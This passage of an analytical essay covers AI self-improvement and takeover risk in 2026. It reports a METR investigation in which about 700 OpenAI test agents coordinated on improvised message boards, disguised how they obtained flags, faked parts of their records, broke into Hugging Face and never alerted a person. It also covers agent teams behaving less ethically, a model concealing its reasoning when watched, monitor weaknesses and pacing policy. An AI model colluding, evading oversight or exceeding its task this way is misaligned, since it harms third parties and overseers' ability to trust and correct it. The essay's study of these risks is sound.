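Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where they say standards can be lower. They also warn that AI systems still sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and that systems that do well on benchmarks do not always make real work more productive.

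Chan and colleagues also cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 study by the economist Tom Cunningham and others. They read it as showing that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Naam estimates that the gains are much further from that level. Both conclusions rely on data that mostly come from the companies.

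### Whether machine learning will follow mathematics

Christiano thinks AI research may follow the same pattern as mathematics, where AI systems produced a sudden burst of results in the autumn of 2026. If so, today's small speed-ups would be a poor guide to next year's. A company might see little benefit from its copies until they became good enough to finish whole projects, and then see a great deal of progress at once.

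Mathematics is a good precedent for how suddenly AI systems can become capable of research, but a much weaker one for what happens afterwards. A proof needs no experiments, whereas a copy with a promising idea in machine learning still has to train a model to test it. The mathematical results therefore support Tadepalli's finding that capability is improving quickly, but provide no evidence about σ.

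Some forecasters now expect the loop to produce an intelligence explosion very soon. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

A laboratory could test the compute objection before then. It could give several teams of copies the same number of chips for experiments, make some teams ten or a hundred times larger than others, and measure how much faster the larger teams improved a model. If the largest team was barely faster than the smallest, σ would probably be low for that kind of work, unless the copies had hindered one another. The test would be more informative if the laboratory then tried the improvements on a much larger model, since the argument is largely about whether small experiments can predict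 results at that scale.

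## Whether copies would act together against their overseers

Karnofsky's argument that copies of ordinary ability could overpower humanity depends on the copies acting together. If a million copies each cheated at their own tasks, people could deal with them one at a time. There was little evidence on whether copies would act together until July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack that no person had asked for.

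### Why copies might cooperate unprompted

Copies of one model have the same dispositions, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If ten people each have a 50% chance of joining a plot and decide independently, all ten will join about one time in a thousand, whereas ten copies with the same 50% chance that always decide alike will all join half the time. Real copies fall somewhere between these two cases because their tasks and information differ.

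Copies may also understand one another with little explanation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside study of the July attack, describes agents that immediately understood messages too terse to make sense on their own. The investigators suggest that the agents already shared a lot of background because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

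Training can make agents more inclined to work together. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents without the tool had sometimes improvised other channels. This was rare, but training reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

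Copies may also cooperate because the same program scores them all. Suppose it would take 50 hours of work to find a way to fool that program, and each of 100 copies has ten hours left. No copy could find one alone, but if each spent half an hour on it, all of them could use the result.

People in this position are tempted to leave the work to others. A copy might be less tempted if it expects the other copies to reason as it does, because they would then all shirk if it did. METR noticed no such free-riding among the OpenAI agents.

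### What could keep copies apart

An owner could give copies conflicting tasks, for instance by rewarding one copy for finding mistakes in another's code. The two could still collude if the copy that wrote the code planted harmless mistakes for the reviewer to find.

Preventing copies from exchanging messages is a simpler barrier to joint action. They might still do the same thing at the same moment, but they could not divide up a complicated plan or change it together when something went wrong.

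Copies might also report one another, but copies of one model would not decide independently. If they did, and each of 700 copies had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none of them would is less than one in a thousand. But if the model has no disposition to report, a thousand copies are no more likely to do it than ten.

### How the message board began

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a security test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that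 OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which the test's creators had not intended. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in a system that all the agents used to install software, asking for ideas. Other agents found the note and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

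Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained the flag, rather than simply submitting it. They had read a paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would check their method, but METR found that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR infers the agents' beliefs from the reasoning they wrote out before acting.

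### How the agents divided the work

On 9 July, a newer agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent a file of notes to the newer agent, which became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

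Other agents ran particular projects, recruited volunteers or tested one another's results. They developed rules for shared files that let an agent veto a plan or ask the rest to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

The organisation often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none answered. Others overwrote shared files or raised false alarms. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped, but it thinks the group reached several milestones that one long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have.

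Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One coordinating agent approved an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another volunteer wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

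These sacrifices look less remarkable given that many of the volunteers believed they had already lost almost any chance of passing, because the scorer would see in their records that they had obtained the flag improperly. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment has a 10% chance of letting 100 others pass, it gives up 0.02 expected passes to gain the others ten. The trade is worthwhile to the agent if it values another agent's success more than a five-hundredth as much as its own.

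Loyalty to the group also had limits. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, but decided the risk to its own task was too high for such a small benefit and cancelled it minutes before finishing. Still, many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs ended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

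On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the public internet. The agents hoped to learn from records stored there how the scorer worked. The next day they broke into the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part altogether. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

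METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
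| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One judged it malicious and refused to take part, but most carried on, like the agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also occasionally restrained one another. When one asked for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did.

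None of them alerted a person. Of the few that considered it, some reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. If each agent had even a small independent chance of reporting, at least one almost certainly would have, so the agents probably shared either a disposition not to report or the lack of an obvious way to do it.

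Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the attack's 11 most important coordinators. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an earlier message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the system that held the board. Replacing the system erased the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running within about a day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

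### What the investigators could not examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of this material for them. METR found that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and it cannot rule out that the copies deliberately misled the investigators.

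The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had successfully faked some of the record of their own actions. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed more convincing ones.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal model to find out. OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential details from their report, but METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

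### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents had begun to misbehave in training two months earlier, on much more ordinary work. On 8 May an agent that could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through to the internet. It acted alone and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing protein file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, which OpenAI identifies as the start of the first message board.

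The agents on that board did coordinate. By late May they had used information from the board to reach the internet, and between 26 June and 4 July they shared commands and credentials while controlling part of OpenAI's software system.

Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure again on 19 July. Some were copies of a different internal model, and these copies regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, without exchanging any messages with those agents. An owner who replaces a misbehaving model may therefore also have to remove whatever its copies left in shared systems.

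The problem is not confined to one developer. METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents too.

### Groups that behave worse without a plot

Even if no copy wants to deceive anyone, a group may do things that a single copy would refuse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In each of their 12 tasks, a better business result conflicted with ethical behaviour.

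In ten of the tasks, teams of managers, specialists and "interns" exchanged emails and wrote a joint business proposal. These tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One was about a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits, as the lender Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, teams wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The most popular articles tended to be false, and the cheapest treatment policies missed more sick patients.

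Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents got better business results on average than single agents but behaved less ethically. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI grader gave the business proposals an average ethics score of 0.42 for teams and 0.85 for single agents. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them gave average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference.

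The researchers think dividing up the work caused much of the problem. An agent that had to produce a financial projection did not consider whether the whole plan was legal, and when another agent raised the question, its colleagues sometimes stopped emailing it. On the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

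A newer model removed most of the difference on two kinds of task but not on the third:

| Task | How much lower teams scored on ethics, Opus 4.1 | How much lower teams scored on ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor both alone and in teams, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Shen and colleagues also found little difference between the settings for two OpenAI models, though one of them scored poorly on ethics even alone. Groups are therefore not always worse, but tests of one copy cannot establish that a team is safe.

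This is weaker evidence about a takeover than the Hugging Face attack, because the researchers gave the teams their goals and told them to work together. It is more relevant to what an owner might overlook. If a fleet divided a dangerous project into a thousand harmless-looking jobs, copies that would refuse the whole project might each do their part.

### Learned tactics or the start of a takeover

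Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view of the July attack in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. Christiano also thinks the attack covered much of the path to a takeover.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, argues that the agents were using tactics that training had rewarded. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment and switched off its standard safeguards. The essay sees little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition" and says that every prominent incident has involved models in settings designed to test their limits.

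OpenAI's findings support most of this account. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and received a reward for the copy. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July attack, and that agents were more likely to use the message board when they could reason for longer.

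But the essay is wrong about the settings, because the May incidents began with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file, in training that was not meant to test the agents' limits. Whether the agents wanted something also matters less than the essay suggests, since Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in if they were repeating what training had rewarded. For predicting a takeover, it matters more whether these tactics would appear in other settings and whether they would lead agents to seek control of anything beyond their scores.

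METR has called for independent investigators to look into both, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It wants them to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further under different conditions. Several observations would help to decide between the two readings:

- **Changes to training.** A developer could retrain the model without rewarding cheating or improvised messages. If the copies then stopped colluding, the behaviour was probably a learned tactic that developers can remove. If they went on colluding in less visible ways, Cotra and Christiano would have a stronger case.
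- **Behaviour after success.** Agents that only want a high score should stop once they have secured it. In July the main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection to their tasks there. This fits a narrow aim, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.
- **Concealment from people.** Agents planning a takeover would have to hide it from their overseers. METR found that the July agents often reasoned about evading automatic checks but very rarely about evading people. That favours the essay's reading, although GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching.
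- **An easy way to report.** Some agents said they had nobody to tell. A developer could repeat the test with a clearly marked channel to a person. If the copies still stayed silent, the lack of a channel would no longer be an excuse.

### What the attack implies for AGI

The conditions in July were unusual for a product, but some would be normal for AGI copies doing research. OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that kept working on them for a long time. Researchers often work for years on problems that turn out to have no solution, and an owner would want copies that did not give up easily.

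Isolation would also be much harder to maintain. OpenAI tried to keep its test agents apart, whereas the owner of a research swarm would give the copies a message board so that they could share results. The July agents sent an average of nearly 60 messages and files each in about five days. At that rate, a million copies would send about 12 million a day, and the owner would have to search them for any sign of a plot.

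Mixing different models might not do much to prevent cooperation either. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of the internal model used the same board and joined the same attack, so cooperation did not depend on identical weights. But both models came from one company, and models trained less similarly might cooperate less readily.

However, an owner of AGI copies could turn on the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task. It also found that an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July transcripts it tested. But OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards, and neither test involved an AGI, which might recognise the reviewer and look for a way around it.

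A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk in a large fleet. If 2% of copies would attack without safeguards and 0.02% would with them, a million copies would still include 200 attackers. They would be much less dangerous alone than with the rest of the fleet helping them, so the danger would depend largely on whether the other copies joined in as readily as the agents did in July.

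## Whether the number or pace of copies can be limited

An owner who feared that 200 copies in a million might attack could run fewer copies, or let them do less work between checks. Governments could also limit all companies at once by restricting the training of stronger models, the number of copies each company runs, the share of those copies that work on improving AI, or the amount of work the copies may do before people review it.

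### What each limit would do

A limit on training would keep more dangerous models from existing, so nobody could steal them and they could not escape. The simplest limit caps the compute a company may use to train one model. Rodriguez (2026) compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold models at the same level.

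Inspectors could check compliance with a cap on the size of training runs fairly easily, because the largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. But a company could use the chips freed by the cap to run more copies of a model it already had, so limiting training alone might increase the number of copies.

A cap on the number of copies would reduce the amount of work people have to review and the workforce an owner could use to seize power. It would also take copies away from hospitals and laboratories. Copies are also hard to count from outside. In the earlier example of memory limits, the same chips could run 4,000 fast copies or 190,000 slower ones, and an inspector who saw only the building and its electricity bill could not tell which. A cap on each project's inference compute would be easier to define, but inspectors would need the company's records to enforce it.

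A limit on the share of copies that improve AI would slow the feedback loop and leave the rest of the fleet free for medicine and other work. Kokotajlo, for example, suggests that companies cut AI research from about half of their compute to perhaps a tenth, which would shrink the research fleet to a fifth of its former size. At Toby Ord's values of λ, research would still go at a third to a half of its old pace. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the research fleet would be back to its old size in about eight months, so the permitted share would have to keep falling.

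Outsiders would find this limit hard to check, because a copy speeding up a database may be doing nearly the same work as one speeding up a training run. Companies can at least report their own figures. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Anthropic disclosed in September that about 6% of its research and development compute had recently gone to safety. The company added that any leading developer could regularly publish such measurements using a public method.

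Limits on unreviewed work would stop a plot or a mistake from going far before a person noticed. Suppose a copy works 50 times as fast as a person and has to stop for review after the equivalent of a 40-hour week, which takes it 48 minutes. If the review takes two hours, the copy spends 71% of its time waiting. The company could use the chips for other copies while it waits, but those would need reviewers too. An inspector with access to the company's systems could compare a sample of the copies' logs with the reviewers' approvals.

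Any of these limits could apply all the time or only after a model reaches a dangerous capability. Rodriguez likes the logic of these checkpoints, because a company that can show its model is safe hardly has to wait. She worries that safety tests are not good enough. OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. She reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A checkpoint also comes late, because the dangerous model already exists by then.

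### The case for slowing down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei took up the phrase two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that he changed his mind about speed because AI systems had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, if it were as misaligned as those agents, could take over computers across the whole internet.

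Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or to act on their own, and he compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

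1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

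In the last of his Toronto lectures, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, Paul Christiano argues that people should probably slow down now and keep to a slower pace until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply when it matters most.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said companies could, however, withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not limit the copies a company runs for its own research, which drive the feedback loop.

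### A waiting period before a model helps build the next one

In a more detailed proposal published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen.

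The effect of a wait depends on how quickly a company could otherwise build each model. The table shows how many generations a company could complete in a year if it started work on the next model only after the wait.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| One month | 12 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| One week | 52 | 17 | 5 | 4 |

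A 14-day wait would hardly affect a company that needs six months for each model, but it would cut the pace of a runaway loop that produces a new model every week by two-thirds. Companies could therefore adopt it early with little disruption. It would still give testers very little time. If they need three months to find out how a model might be dangerous, only the longest of these waits is enough.

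The table overstates the effect, because copies of the older model could keep working during the wait and prepare larger improvements for each generation. An evaluator inside the company could check compliance with the rule by looking at which model's weights the research copies use.

### OpenAI's measure of progress

OpenAI wants to base limits on how capable a model has become instead of on time or compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes measuring this by perplexity during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so a lower value means better prediction.

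Pachocki published several of OpenAI's results as logarithms. The middle column below converts them back, on the usual assumption that they are natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model of 2026 | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
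| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Small changes in the number have accompanied very large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He wants developers to agree on a level they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. He also wants them to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). He thinks this is urgent because AI systems could produce many improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for research on monitoring to keep up.

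The measure improves on a compute ceiling because it would register a more efficient algorithm as well as a larger computer. But it doesn't capture gains made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and to work as agents. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed all of that. Perplexity is also the same for one copy as for a million, so limiting it would not restrict how many copies run.

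Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, but Microsoft has measured one of its models on the same dataset and reported 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). So rivals can compare results if they want to. Under a binding limit, though, a company would gain if its model looked worse than it was, and it is easy to make a model predict badly. An outside evaluator would therefore have to run the test on the weights the company actually uses.

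Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, built on the idea by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains, the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI leaves the standards to an agreement among laboratories, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

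### Whether a rival would stop too

The most common argument against slowing down is that a rival may not do the same. An example shows when this argument holds. Two developers each choose whether to go slowly or race. Coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 50, but both get nothing if there is a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it comes first.

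Assume a 5% risk of catastrophe if both developers go slowly. The columns give one developer's expected points under two views of how dangerous racing is.

| What the developers do | Racing is fairly risky (20% if one races, 30% if both do) | Racing is very risky (40% if one races, 50% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 71 | 71 |
| It races, its rival goes slowly | 80 | 60 |
| It goes slowly, its rival races | 40 | 30 |
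| Both race | 53 | 38 |

If racing is fairly risky, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to go slowly would therefore not be enough. A penalty worth nine points would remove the incentive to race, but it would have to be three times as large if inspectors caught only one violation in three.

If racing is very risky, a developer gains nothing by racing against a slow rival, so it races only if it expects the rival to race. Two developers who could each verify that the other was going slowly would both have reason to keep going slowly. Verification could therefore solve this version of the problem almost by itself. Anyone who shares Christiano's view of the odds should think developers face this version, which explains why Amodei puts evaluators first.

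The result also depends on how bad it is to come second. In the table, racing alone stops being worthwhile once it carries a risk above 29%. If second place is worth nothing, because the winner would be a hostile dictatorship, the threshold rises to about 53%. A government that feared this might race even if it accepted Christiano's 50% estimate. But the example counts only the developers' interests, and a catastrophe would also harm everyone else, most of whom have no prize to win.

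A leader can delay somewhat without any agreement and still stay ahead. If its rival keeps going at the same pace, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so Amodei's extra year or two would use up a lead of the same length. He wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips away from China and preventing the theft of models. Rodriguez points out that a leader would lose more by delaying once a rival's copies did all of its research, which strengthens the case for slowing down early.

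Delay could also harm patients. If a 90-day wait postponed a cure for the disease in the earlier example, which kills a million people a year, about 250,000 more people would die. Some waits would not postpone a cure, because companies could keep running existing models, and Rodriguez thinks people have barely begun to use what those models can do. Limiting the share of copies that work on improving AI might even free some for medicine in the short run, though better models would arrive more slowly.

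### Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September plan. In the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that President Xi Jinping replied that the plan came from a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

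China's objection has some force, since the plan asks it to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps denying it chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz responds to the opposite fear, that China would overtake a slower America. He thinks the American lead is large enough to make this manageable. Neither side has completely ruled out cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has since set up an incident hotline with China, though the hotline imposes no limits.

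An agreement between the two countries would also need inspections that neither now allows. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a large data centre, but not what share of the copies running there were improving AI. IFP, an American policy organisation, recommends that intelligence agencies get better at following foreign AI development. Better intelligence could help detect a violation, though a government would hesitate to rely on it alone.

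### What companies have done so far

Companies have voluntarily slowed down several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security. In September, after further incidents, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It then halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Mowshowitz reported that by late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

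Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if safety and security were still not good enough. Global News reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and the company limited internal use of one model while continuing to test it.

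The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses were more than gestures, but they were short given the pace of research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At twice the old pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would catch up with its old schedule six weeks after resuming.

Voluntary promises have not lasted well either. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Rodriguez notes that OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own rules in 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Both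 exceptions follow the reasoning in the table, that a company has little reason to slow down alone if it expects its rival to race.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It might help companies verify one another's practices, but it does not cap the number of copies or the speed of research.

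### Rules for models that stay inside a company

A law that applies only when a company releases a model would miss the copies most likely to speed up AI research, which the company would run internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. It does not require them to get permission before training a model or running a million copies of it.

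Mowshowitz doubts that written assessments have much force. He says that Anthropic prepared one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another that it treats as the real one, and he expects less careful companies to game such requirements. Amodei also wants more than written assessments. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that he called in June for mandatory tests of several dangers, including automated AI research. His November proposal would cover models that companies use only internally and would let regulators block either training or deployment.

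Regulators would need staff who understand what they are inspecting. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI agency, a budget of at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI.

Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing to inspectors that exists now. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, with access similar to that of employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such people can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research is a good sign, because a limit on self-improvement would need that kind of measurement.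 But Mowshowitz says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Six people would also struggle to follow 30,000 agents without relying on AI systems to read the logs.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go beyond pacing and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid arguments over how many days a company should wait, but someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful and look for them inside the companies. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes an AI law more likely, though Trump could veto it.
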